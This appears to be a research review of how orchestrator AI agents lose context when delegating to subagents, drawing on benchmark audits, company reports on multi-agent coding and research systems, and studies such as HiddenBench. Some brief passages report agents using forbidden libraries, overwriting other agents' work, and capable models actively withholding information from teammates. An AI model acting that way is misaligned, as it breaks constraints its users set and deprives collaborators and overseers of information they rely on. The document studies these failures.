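In one attempt at the contract-checking task, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the orchestrator's brief mentioned an optional list of files and said that the document text was "whatever is in the input", but left out the field name `file_data`. The subagent had to write code that opened the attachment, so the code tried other reasonable names, first `content`, then `data`, then `b64`. None was correct, and the finished agent never saw the contracts it was supposed to check.

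It scored 0.37 out of 1, presumably because the scoring gives partial credit. In another attempt at the same task, the brief told the subagent to decode the file data, and that agent scored 0.50.

A subagent running the same model as the orchestrator knows how to decode a file and what programmers usually call such a field, but it can't work out the name of this particular field.

### How often it happened

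Srivastava and colleagues then searched 292 builds (finished attempts with code to inspect) by seven models. They counted a handoff loss when the orchestrator had a required field name, none of its briefs included that name, and the resulting agent failed because of the omission. This happened in 29 builds (9.9%), and the missing name was `file_data` every time.

The overall percentage understates the problem because 166 of the builds were for tasks without attachments, which didn't need the name. The orchestrator lost the name in 23.0% of the 126 builds that did need it: 24 of 42 for contract checking, 4 of 42 for slides and 1 of 42 for customer calls. The specification for the customer-call task repeats the instruction to decode `file_data`, while the one for contract checking has no section on input format. A detail seems more likely to reach the brief if it also appears in the material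 about the task, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

The audit also covered 25 failures involving the fields that a finished agent has to include in its answers, and none was a handoff loss. In six of them, the subagent had the field names and still made a mistake. In the other 19, the orchestrator had never asked the customer for the names, so giving the subagent a perfect copy of the orchestrator's context wouldn't have helped. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, drew out only 65% of the requirements that the simulated customer could have supplied, compared with 83% for human participants.

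Handoff loss is probably more common than the audit shows. If an orchestrator passed on the field name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counted the failure as a coding mistake. More importantly, a program can search for a literal string like `file_data`, but it can't easily check whether a brief conveyed a business rule or a customer's answer, and the audit didn't count losses of that kind.

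On the contract-checking task, builds that lost the field name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Weaker models lost the name more often, so the gap can't all be attributed to the missing name. The table compares each model's losses with its average score on an airline reservations task, where this loss can't occur because there are no attachments.

| Model | Builds that lost the field name | Mean score on the airline task |
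|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 | 15% |

The three models at the bottom, which account for 21 of the 29 losses, would probably have built worse contract checkers even with perfect briefs. The two Opus 4.8 builds described above differ by 0.13, half the overall gap, but one pair is too few to tell how large the effect is.

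On the same check, native harnesses, the coding tools made by a model's own developer, had no such failures. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, each read attachments correctly in all 18 builds. In those set-ups, the agent that writes the code also reads the specification from a file. The handoff therefore very likely caused the losses, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use the field name when they had it.

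### Will better models solve the problem?

The counts by model suggest that they will. The newest Claude model in the audit never lost the field name, while its predecessor lost it in more than a fifth of the relevant builds and the weakest models in more than a third. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models largely avoid the interface failures the researchers could measure. They suspect the difference depends on how well a model keeps track of important details over a long task.

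Eighteen builds are too few to rule out occasional losses. If Opus 5's true rate of losing the name were 15%, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 18 builds without a loss. It is even less clear whether other kinds of detail follow the same pattern. A field name is an exact, plainly technical string in the orchestrator's standing instructions. A strong model may learn to copy such strings but still leave out a customer's passing remark or the reason for a decision.

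Opus 5 never lost the field name in Srivastava and colleagues' harness, yet it scored 44.7% there and 59.1% in Claude Code. (These scores take the worst of three separately built agents on each test case.) Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap probably comes partly from other context the orchestrator failed to pass on.

The details give only weak support for that. Both scores come from runs in which the model also wrote its own tests and used them to improve the agent. In those runs, Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as the researchers' harness. More than half of the gap comes from one task, invoice checking, in which two of the three agents built in the researchers' harness returned answers in the wrong format. The audit attributes no failures of that kind to handoffs. Without the self-improvement step, the two harnesses used about the same number of tokens,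 and Opus 5 scored higher in the researchers' harness (55.7% compared with 51.7%). A large hidden loss of context should have lowered its score in those runs too, unless some other advantage of the harness made up for it.

*PerspectiveGap* is better evidence that omissions persist in strong models, because it covers more than field names. When models only had to assign information, so that paraphrasing couldn't affect the result, GPT-5.4 included 93.4% of what the agents needed, GPT-5.5 96.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.3%. Claude Opus improved from 94.2% in version 4.7 to 95.3% in version 4.8. Omissions are becoming less common, but the strongest models still left out about one required item in 25 when choosing from a short, complete list. Oversharing has not declined as steadily. In this format, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on the distractor about once per scenario, compared with about once every 43 scenarios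 for GPT-5.5.

Newer models aren't reliably better at other parts of delegation either. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on when they delegate, which subagents they choose and whether delegating helps, but not on what their briefs contain. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 came sixth and seventh out of eight. Sol used subagents in 93.5% of the tasks the researchers marked as not needing any, while Sonnet 5 used none in 39.3% of the tasks marked as needing them. Both ran in a harness based on another company's coding tool, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

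Lan and colleagues argue that ordinary text rarely shows one agent briefing another. If that is why models delegate poorly, training should help. When they gave a small research model a delegation tool, the model never used it. After they trained it on successful runs of their system, it delegated heavily, and its score on BrowseComp rose from 43.4 to 68.1. Part of that improvement was in general research skill, since the trained model also did better with delegation switched off, scoring 52.0 on a 200-question subset compared with 43.5 for the original.

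The orchestrator was trained only on runs that ended with a correct answer. This favours briefs that contain what the subagent needed to find the answer. It does much less to encourage passing on a restriction, such as the warning about the customer database, because a subagent can break the restriction and still return a correct answer.

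## What have the builders of coding and research agents reported?

Several companies that build coding and research agents have described what went wrong when their agents delegated work. The jobs they describe are longer than those in most benchmarks, and some involved hundreds of agents at once. The companies also explain what they each changed, which is often the best clue to what the subagents had been missing.

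### Flappy Bird, with and without the transcript

In June 2025 Cognition advised most developers against splitting a job among several agents. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, explains why with the imaginary job of building a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes.

An orchestrator splits the job of building a Flappy Bird clone between two subagents but doesn't name the game in either brief. It asks one to "build a moving game background with green pipes and hit boxes" (the areas where the game registers a collision) and the other to build "a bird that you can move up and down". The first subagent's background looks like Super Mario Bros., which also has green pipes, so it fits the brief. The second subagent's bird moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine the two.

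Copying the user's request into both briefs would probably fix this version, since the request names the game. Yan objects that real jobs rarely consist of one sentence. By the time an orchestrator divides the work, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and made tool calls to decide how to split the task. Any detail from those steps could change what a subtask means. If the user later mentioned that the game was for very young children, for example, a copy of the original request would leave that out. His first principle is therefore to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". Other developers call these traces transcripts.

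Yan then gives the subagents the earlier context and runs the example again. Both now know which game they are building, but the bird and the background still have completely different visual styles. Suppose one subagent chooses pixel art and the other smooth shading. Both choices suit a Flappy Bird clone, and nothing in the orchestrator's transcript favours either. The subagents work at the same time and can't see each other's choices, so neither can match the other's style. Yan's other principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

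As with parallel forks, that handoff lost no context, because nobody had chosen a style when the subagents started. The orchestrator could have chosen one before dividing the work, but to prevent every conflict it would have to foresee every choice the two parts need to agree on.

Yan recommends a single agent that does the parts one after another in a continuous context, so that when it draws the bird, its context includes the decisions it made while drawing the background. This is slower than parallel work, and a very long job will overflow the context window. For such jobs, he proposes adding a separate model just to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model to do this, and Yan warns that it is hard to get right. Compression also brings back the problem that sharing transcripts should avoid, because the compressing model has to select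 what later steps will need.

The Flappy Bird example is hypothetical, but Yan also reports a handoff that failed in real products, including Cognition's Devin. In 2024 many large models were bad at producing correctly formatted edits to code, so developers had a large model describe each change in words and a small model rewrite the file from the description. Slight ambiguities in the description often led the small model to make the wrong edit. By 2025 it was more common for one model to decide on a change and make it in the same step, which removed the handoff.

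In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan says that an engineer working with a colleague has to keep track of what the colleague knows, doesn't understand and needs to hear. He thought 2025 models lacked this skill, but expected models to acquire it as they got better at communicating with people. *PerspectiveGap* was designed in 2026 to measure a similar skill.

### What a research brief has to contain

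A day after Yan's post, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a product that does split its work. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents at once, and combines what they find. In early versions, the lead agent's briefs could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others did overlapping research on 2025 supply chains.

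Each subagent's reading of the brief was reasonable. The brief didn't give a period or an industry, and it didn't mention what the other subagents were doing. The lead agent could have explained how it had divided the work, since it wrote all the briefs. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs four things:

- an objective;
- an output format;
- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for the task.

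In an improved brief, the orchestrator might ask for a dated list of the causes of the 2021 car-chip shortage, drawn from industry and government reports, and mention that another subagent is covering current supply chains. The guidance on tools matters because a subagent searching the web will never find something that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

Anthropic's list omits the user's preferences. It also omits what the lead agent has already ruled out, which the later *SearchSwarm* instructions require. The list may be enough for a research question whose wording contains most of what a subagent needs, but it would not be enough for a coding task with a standing rule about the customer database.

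Anthropic's early agents distracted each other with too many updates, and some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic responded with rules for how many agents to use, such as one to find a simple fact and two to four for a direct comparison.

The lead agent could also lose its own context. The system truncated contexts longer than 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saved its research plan to an external memory before it started any subagents. If it had lost the plan, it might have had to write later briefs without knowing how they fitted together. Anthropic met a related problem when it built a harness for long-running coding work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't do well enough on long tasks with compaction alone, so the harness passed the work to a new agent with an empty context. That agent could continue only if the handoff document described the state of the work well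 enough.

In the research system, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't correct them while they worked. A subagent that misread its brief therefore kept working from the misreading until it finished.

Anthropic advised against using multi-agent systems when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding tasks as an example. It therefore largely agreed with Yan about coding.

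### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried large-scale parallel coding anyway. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents that worked on a web browser for close to a week in early 2026. (Lin counts more than a million lines of code, five times the figure that Yan gives.)

At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. The file showed each agent what the others were currently doing, which a brief cannot do, but agents left the file locked or changed it without locking it first. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. With no agent in charge, they also avoided difficult tasks.

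Cursor then separated planners, which divide up the job, from workers, which write the code. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's fuller account, describes workers as "unaware of the larger system". Each one works on its own copy of the code, doesn't communicate with other workers, and sends its planner a written report at the end. Cursor deliberately gave workers little context and relied on planners to write specific tasks, which is nearly the opposite of Yan's advice to share full transcripts.

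The context that Lin describes as missing was mostly left out by the people who set the job. They told the agents to implement web specifications but not which parts mattered most, and the agents went deep into features that few sites use. The team took reasonable speed for granted, but the agents didn't give it enough weight until the team told them to explicitly and enforced time limits. The browser was also supposed to be built from scratch, but the agents used some outside libraries until the instructions for a later run named the forbidden ones.

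Lin blames the instructions rather than the harness. This is convincing for expectations that nobody wrote down. As in *AppSci-Bench*, copying the orchestrator's context can't supply what the user never said. But Lin doesn't trace any of the written requirements through the layers of planners, so some may have been lost there.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project that had no orchestrator. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that could build Linux. Every session started in a fresh container with no context, so the agent spent significant time working out the state of the project. Carlini therefore instructed the agents to keep detailed README and progress files. Agents that were stuck on a bug often also kept a list of failed approaches, which would save later agents from repeating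 them.

These notes didn't prevent agents from duplicating work. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could choose a different one. But building the Linux kernel was one large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by dividing the work differently, not by giving the agents more information. He compiled a random selection of most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler, so the agents ran into different bugs.

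In the same month, Lopopolo (2026) described in *Harness engineering* how an OpenAI team used Codex to write all the code for an internal product, about a million lines. The main handoffs were from people to successive runs of the agent, but these too failed when the agent lacked context. A design decision the team made on Slack "effectively doesn't exist" for an agent that can't see the discussion.

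The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file left less room for the task and the relevant documents, agents missed important constraints, and nobody kept the rules up to date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, including plans with a log of decisions made so far. Each agent starts with the short file and opens the others as needed.

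### Managers that know less than their subagents

By April 2026, Cognition had built a version of Devin that manages other Devins. Yan gives examples of work too large for an afternoon, such as a change affecting a dozen services. The manager splits the job, starts "child" agents on the parts and coordinates their progress. Making the agents behave coherently took more work than Cognition expected.

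One fault was that managers gave overly detailed orders, the opposite of Anthropic's vague briefs. Yan attributes the excess detail to training on small delegated tasks, and it backfired when the manager didn't know the codebase well. Suppose a manager that has never opened the payments code tells a child to add a retry function to a particular file. If the codebase already has such a function elsewhere, a child that follows the brief will write a duplicate. Once the child has read the code, it knows more about that part of the task than its manager does. A manager can therefore safely be detailed about a task's goal and boundaries, but should specify the method only as far as it knows the code.

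A manager that wrongly assumes its children share its state has little reason to write a decision into the brief, which could explain some omissions that look like carelessness. Yan doesn't give examples.

He says that both of these problems took dedicated work to fix, as did the children's failure to report discoveries that their siblings could use. Cognition is still improving on all three, but he doesn't describe the fixes.

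His general rule is that only one agent should write. Other agents can search, review or give advice, as the "smart friend" does. The decisions implicit in the edits then all come from the same context, so they can't clash as the bird and the background did. The rule also makes an incomplete brief less dangerous. If a search subagent misunderstands its task and returns the wrong file, the orchestrator can notice and ask again before anything changes.

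It is unclear how the rule applies to Cognition's managers. Yan mentions a feature spread over ten pull requests (separate sets of proposed changes). A manager would presumably divide that work among several child agents that all write code.

OpenAI's guide to Codex subagents similarly recommends starting with parallel agents for work that is mostly reading, such as exploring code, and taking more care when several agents edit at once.

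But Codex may share more context by default than these recommendations suggest. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user compares two machines with the same set-up. On one, 360 subagents started from a long conversation and used 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance as 352 subagents that started from a new session on the other. A second user had Codex examine its own source code and concluded that a subagent inherits the parent's retained conversation unless the call specifies less.

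According to that user, the copy leaves out reasoning and some records of tool calls. If so, Codex follows Yan's sharing principle by default, except that a subagent may lack reasoning the orchestrator still has. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in the thread. Instructions posted there as a remedy tell Codex not to copy the conversation unless the task needs it, because the users wanted to save their allowance.

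### Cursor's rebuilt swarm

Cursor kept developing systems in which many agents write at the same time, an arrangement Cognition avoids. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares an old and a new version of Cursor's harness with the same job, models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade the result.

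Two planners that didn't know about each other built the same thing in different ways, which Lin calls "split-brain design". This failure resembled the Flappy Bird example on a larger scale. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no question is decided in more than one part of the job. In the Flappy Bird example, this would mean choosing the game's visual style before starting work on the bird and the background.

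Planners that knew about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor had them record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision now references the relevant document. When two planners unknowingly contradict each other, another agent merges their documents, and the references show which code has to change.

Cursor's workers had trouble even when they could get the context they were missing. When two of them edited the same file, each needed to take in the other's context and combine the changes. Instead, they overwrote the other agent's work or abandoned their own, so Cursor had a neutral agent resolve conflicts.

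Cursor also tried a "Field Guide", a folder of notes that the agents write and maintain. Every new agent automatically gets the folder's index, and a line limit forces the agents to choose what to keep.

The table compares the two harnesses with Grok 4.5 as the model for every agent. Cursor stopped the old harness's run in under two hours, while the new harness ran for four.

| | Old harness | New harness |
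|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old run's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language for querying databases. Across four combinations of models, the new harness passed 73% to 85% of the tests by the four-hour limit, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one.

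This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in these reports, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from sharing decisions better. Cursor changed many other things between the versions, including the version-control system and how agents reviewed finished work, and Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a great deal.

Two of the runs used the same worker model with different planners. Claude Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8 did, but its workers used several times as many as Opus's workers. Perhaps less detailed plans left the workers more to find out. Lin doesn't test that explanation, and the difference could also be due to chance, since there is only one reported run for each planner.

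### How much do these reports prove?

The reports are good evidence that these failures happen, because Anthropic and Cognition could inspect what their own agents did. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failures happen. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its early briefs were as vague as the semiconductor one, and Cognition gives no figures for its managers' mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't give results from before and after it improved the briefs. The 90.2% gain it reports is for the whole research system over a single agent, so it doesn't show how much the better briefs helped.

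Each company also chose what to publish. Cursor left GPT-5.6 Sol out of its SQLite comparison because the model went into "runaway spirals" and there was no time to adjust the prompts. Lin discloses this, but the published results still exclude a model that worked badly with the harness.

All of these companies sell what they are writing about. Cognition argued against multi-agent systems in 2025 and for a limited kind in 2026, when it had one to sell, though models had also improved by then. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and it charges developers by the token. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that SpaceX recently bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion. Lin's post calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model" and credits large savings to Composer 2.5, Cursor's own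 model.

These interests give the companies a reason to exaggerate how well their products work, but not to invent embarrassing failures, so their accounts of what went wrong are more credible than their claims of success.

In its January post, Cursor described agents making "meaningful progress" with "minimal conflicts". Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported going back through 100 versions of the browser's code without finding one that compiled cleanly. Lin later explained that requiring every change to be free of errors had slowed the whole system, so Cursor accepted a small, steady error rate. He also told Willison that the team never meant the browser to be usable and wanted to observe how the agents behaved. That is a legitimate aim, but readers of the original post could easily have concluded that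 the coordination worked better than it did.

The companies agree that agents misread vague briefs and that agents writing in parallel make conflicting choices. Their agreement is some evidence for both claims, but it isn't fully independent, because Yan cites both the Anthropic research system and the Cursor browser, and all of these products ran on models from a few developers.

Some of the reports also went out of date quickly. In June 2025 Yan observed that Claude Code never worked in parallel with its subagents and usually gave them only questions to answer. The observation about parallel work no longer holds, because Claude Code now runs subagents in the background.

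The largest projects are also unusual because, as Yan points out, the browser and the compiler had simple, checkable criteria for success, which most software lacks. Tests can expose a missing technical requirement, but they wouldn't show that a subagent had changed the customer database before Friday. Most agents also work under closer supervision. In a late 2025 study cited by The Decoder, 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that person can often supply whatever the brief left out.

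None of these builders published a comparison of the same job done with short briefs, with full transcripts and by a single agent.

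## What fails to come back, and does delegation cost accuracy?

When a subagent finishes, the orchestrator normally gets its final message without the searches, errors and uncertainty behind it. Suppose a subagent has to find the year a lamp went on sale. It can't open the manufacturer's site, reads two shop pages that disagree, and returns the likelier year, "2026". Another subagent might find the manufacturer's announcement and also return "2026". The orchestrator gets the same message in both cases, so it can't tell a guess from a well-supported answer.

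The subagent could mention its doubts, but it is badly placed to judge which ones matter. It usually writes its report without the user's words, which the orchestrator often has in context when writing a brief, and without knowing what the other subagents have found. For example, a blocked page may seem too minor to mention, but an orchestrator about to send four more subagents to the same site needs to know about it.

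### One agent or several, with the same search tools

In November 2026, *Lost in Delegation* by Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues tested whether delegation makes answers less accurate. The researchers asked four models for facts that are easy to check: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, countries' GDP growth, and the launch years of award-winning products. Most questions covered three to five items, such as four countries.

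Each of the four datasets has older facts, from 2021 or before, and newer facts, from 2025 or 2026. The newer facts became available only after the models' training data ended, so the older facts could be in a model's weights, but the model had to look up the newer ones.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. Each answered the questions in four set-ups:

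- *no tools*, in which the model relied on memory;
- *single agent*, in which one agent searched the web and opened pages itself;
- *forced delegation*, in which an orchestrator without search tools had to give every item to a subagent;
- *optional delegation*, in which the orchestrator could also answer from memory.

Subagents ran on the same model as their orchestrator, started with a fresh context and returned only a final answer. For a question about five books, a single agent could run up to 10 searches and open up to 15 pages. An orchestrator could make up to 10 subagent calls, each allowing 2 searches and 3 page visits, so delegation allowed up to twice as many searches and page visits in total.

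| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on the older facts. The models got about half of these right without tools, so the orchestrator and its subagents often had the answer in their shared weights and didn't depend on what they told each other. On the newer facts, delegation lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points.

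Four models, four datasets and two periods give 32 comparisons. Optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22, better in 7 and the same in 3. Forced delegation did worse in 21, better in 10 and the same in 1. These counts are only weak evidence that forced delegation does worse, because, ignoring the tie, 31 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time.

The size of the losses is more informative, but they are concentrated in one model, GPT-5. On the newer GDP questions, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On newer books, its score fell from 0.91 as a single agent to 0.52 with optional delegation and 0.60 with forced delegation. Those two results account for more than half of the average loss under forced delegation. Without them, the average loss would be about 4 points.

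Delegation sometimes improved accuracy. Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, and gained up to 25 points on newer products. Claude's accuracy on older products rose from 0.73 to 0.89. But some of the datasets are very small. The one on recent Nobel prizes has only 12 questions, covering 24 laureates, so a gain or loss of ten points there means little.

Letting the orchestrator choose when to delegate didn't prevent the losses. When delegation was optional, orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss-120b recalled the wrong year and author for *The Room on Rue Amélie*, a 2018 novel, but it found the right year when it had to delegate.

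### A novel becomes a song

The researchers traced some of the errors to details the orchestrator had added to the brief. The book question, as the paper quotes it, asks for the release year of each title on a list, without mentioning books. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron, and the subagent correctly returned 2015. The answer fitted the brief, so the orchestrator had no reason to suspect a mistake. The other titles on the list suggested that this one was also a book, but the subagent didn't have them.

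In another case, information was lost in both directions. GPT-5's brief described *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, as a film or short film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed the year 1913. The orchestrator received that year without the search results and used it as its final answer. A single agent can also start with a wrong assumption, but it has the search results that contradict it in its own context.

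These additions were usually helpful for older books. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate, the type of work it added (novel, film or song) was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for newer ones. Any author that orchestrators added for newer books was wrong. When GPT-5 worked alone, the type it added to its first search was right 63% of the time for newer books. It may have done worse as an orchestrator because it was instructed to make each subtask self-contained, which could have encouraged it to fill in details it didn't know.

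Banning such details would remove useful ones too. Naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, for example, helped a subagent find the right novel.

### Blocked pages and repeated questions

Websites blocked agents from opening a page in 13% of attempts by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

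A single agent can change its plan because the error message is in its context. In one GDP run, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

The difference between 73% and the low fifties probably overstates the effect of missing error reports. The items with blocked pages weren't necessarily the same in each set-up, and models differed greatly in how many pages they opened. If delegated agents encountered more blocked pages on harder questions, their accuracy would be lower even with perfect error reports.

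Orchestrators also delegated questions again after receiving the right answer, doing so for 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its subtasks on the older GDP questions, although its final accuracy with delegation was at least 97%. Every call started a new subagent, so the orchestrator couldn't ask the previous one how it had found an answer and had to run another search to check it.

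Open disagreement with a correct answer was much rarer, at 0.3% or less. In one example, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, gave 2022 in its reasoning and concluded that the subagent was wrong. It did not have the subagent's sources, so it could check the date only against its own memory.

GPT-5's subagents also wasted searches. When they searched again for the same item, 19% of the new queries differed from the previous one only in word order, formatting or synonyms, compared with 8% when GPT-5 worked alone. The rate changed little for the other models, so delegation doesn't generally cause this.

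### Attempted fixes

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems with new instructions. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches had almost no effect. On the book questions, the share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

When subagents were also told to report the address of every page they couldn't open, GPT-5's accuracy on the newer GDP questions rose by 8 points under optional delegation, to 0.51, and by 9 points under forced delegation, to 0.44. That recovered only about a sixth of the loss compared with a single agent. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 8 to 9 points. Either missing error reports weren't the main cause of GPT-5's losses, or GPT-5 made poor use of the reports it received.

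The researchers suggest that returning the subagents' full transcripts could reduce the loss, but they didn't test this because delegation is meant to keep the orchestrator's context short. For jobs this small, the full transcripts would probably fit in that context. Subagents could open at most 24 pages for a GDP question, or 60,000 tokens at Anthropic's estimate of 2,500 tokens for an average web page.

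### How well does the test represent delegation?

The questions should have suited subagents. Each question was independent, so no subagent needed another's findings, and none involved design choices on which subagents could clash. Losing accuracy on such simple work suggests that delegation could reduce accuracy more when the parts of a job depend on one another.

But delegation could also help less here than on a longer job. A single agent looking up five books probably builds a transcript of a few tens of thousands of tokens at most, so it has little long-context degradation. Avoiding that degradation is one of the main reasons for using subagents.

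The instructions also differed slightly. The researchers told single agents to search when they didn't know an answer, but told subagents to use the tools "judiciously", and only when unsure. This could have made some subagents rely too much on memory, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5's large losses, because GPT-5 increased its searching the most on newer facts when it delegated.

All four models date from 2025, and newer models write better briefs on some tests, as *AppSci-Bench* found for one field name. A better brief might have prevented the mistake about the song, but it wouldn't necessarily make the subagent's report more complete, because the subagent writes that report and has to decide what to leave out.

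### When each agent has only part of the answer

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had already catalogued many failures of this kind in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They built a taxonomy, MAST, from 150 transcripts, then used it to label more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent systems. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Night We Met* would probably belong in the second group, and the unchecked guess of 1913 in the third. The taxonomy helps developers diagnose a failed run, but it doesn't show whether a single agent would have succeeded at the same task.

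*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that each have private information and act for different people. It finds no counterpart in this setting for three of MAST's failures: lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps. It also finds failures that occur only when information is private. An ordinary orchestrator can still repeat steps when contexts are separate, though, as GPT-5's repeated GDP questions show.

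*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and found that initial mistakes mattered less than failing to repair them, check results or reach agreement. In a third of the runs, agents failed to recover because they stayed anchored to something earlier. The subagent that kept to 1913 after finding the right book made a similar mistake. The study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover.

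HiddenBench tests what happens when every agent has a piece of the answer and no agent knows what the others lack. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted it from experiments with human groups. In one task, four agents have to choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

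- the river is just below the level of the bridge;
- a dam upstream will release water in a minute;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts suggest that neither the bridge nor the tunnel is safe. North Hill is the right choice because it also has a driveway. The facts that all the agents know favour the wrong options, and the agents have to talk to one another to discover this.

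Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best group, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below the same model with full information. Human groups had similar trouble on three tasks from Li and colleagues. They chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% when people had all the facts from the start.

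The researchers made every agent disclose everything in its first message to test whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to combine them. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models could combine the facts once they had them. Merely telling agents to share all their information was less effective. On three tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for a single agent that had everything.

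Discussion also helped GPT-4.1 less in larger groups, raising accuracy by about 35 points with three agents but by less than one point with seven.

These low scores don't estimate how groups perform on everyday work, because Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. HiddenBench also has no orchestrator that could ask each agent for everything it knows, and each agent has only a few sentences to disclose. A research subagent, which may have read 50,000 tokens, has the same difficulty deciding what to report. A fact can seem unimportant to an agent that lacks related information, as the river level does to one that doesn't know about the dam.

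More capable models don't necessarily share more information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told groups of agents to maximise the group's revenue, and the agents lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication and found that several capable models actively withheld information. Small incentives to share helped those models.

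### Which kinds of task gain from several agents?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four team designs had an orchestrator. The table compares the average score of the simpler one, in which subagents communicated only with the orchestrator, with that of a single agent. For SWE-bench Verified, the range covers all four team designs.

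| Benchmark | Kind of work | Relative change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Routine business tasks | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% |
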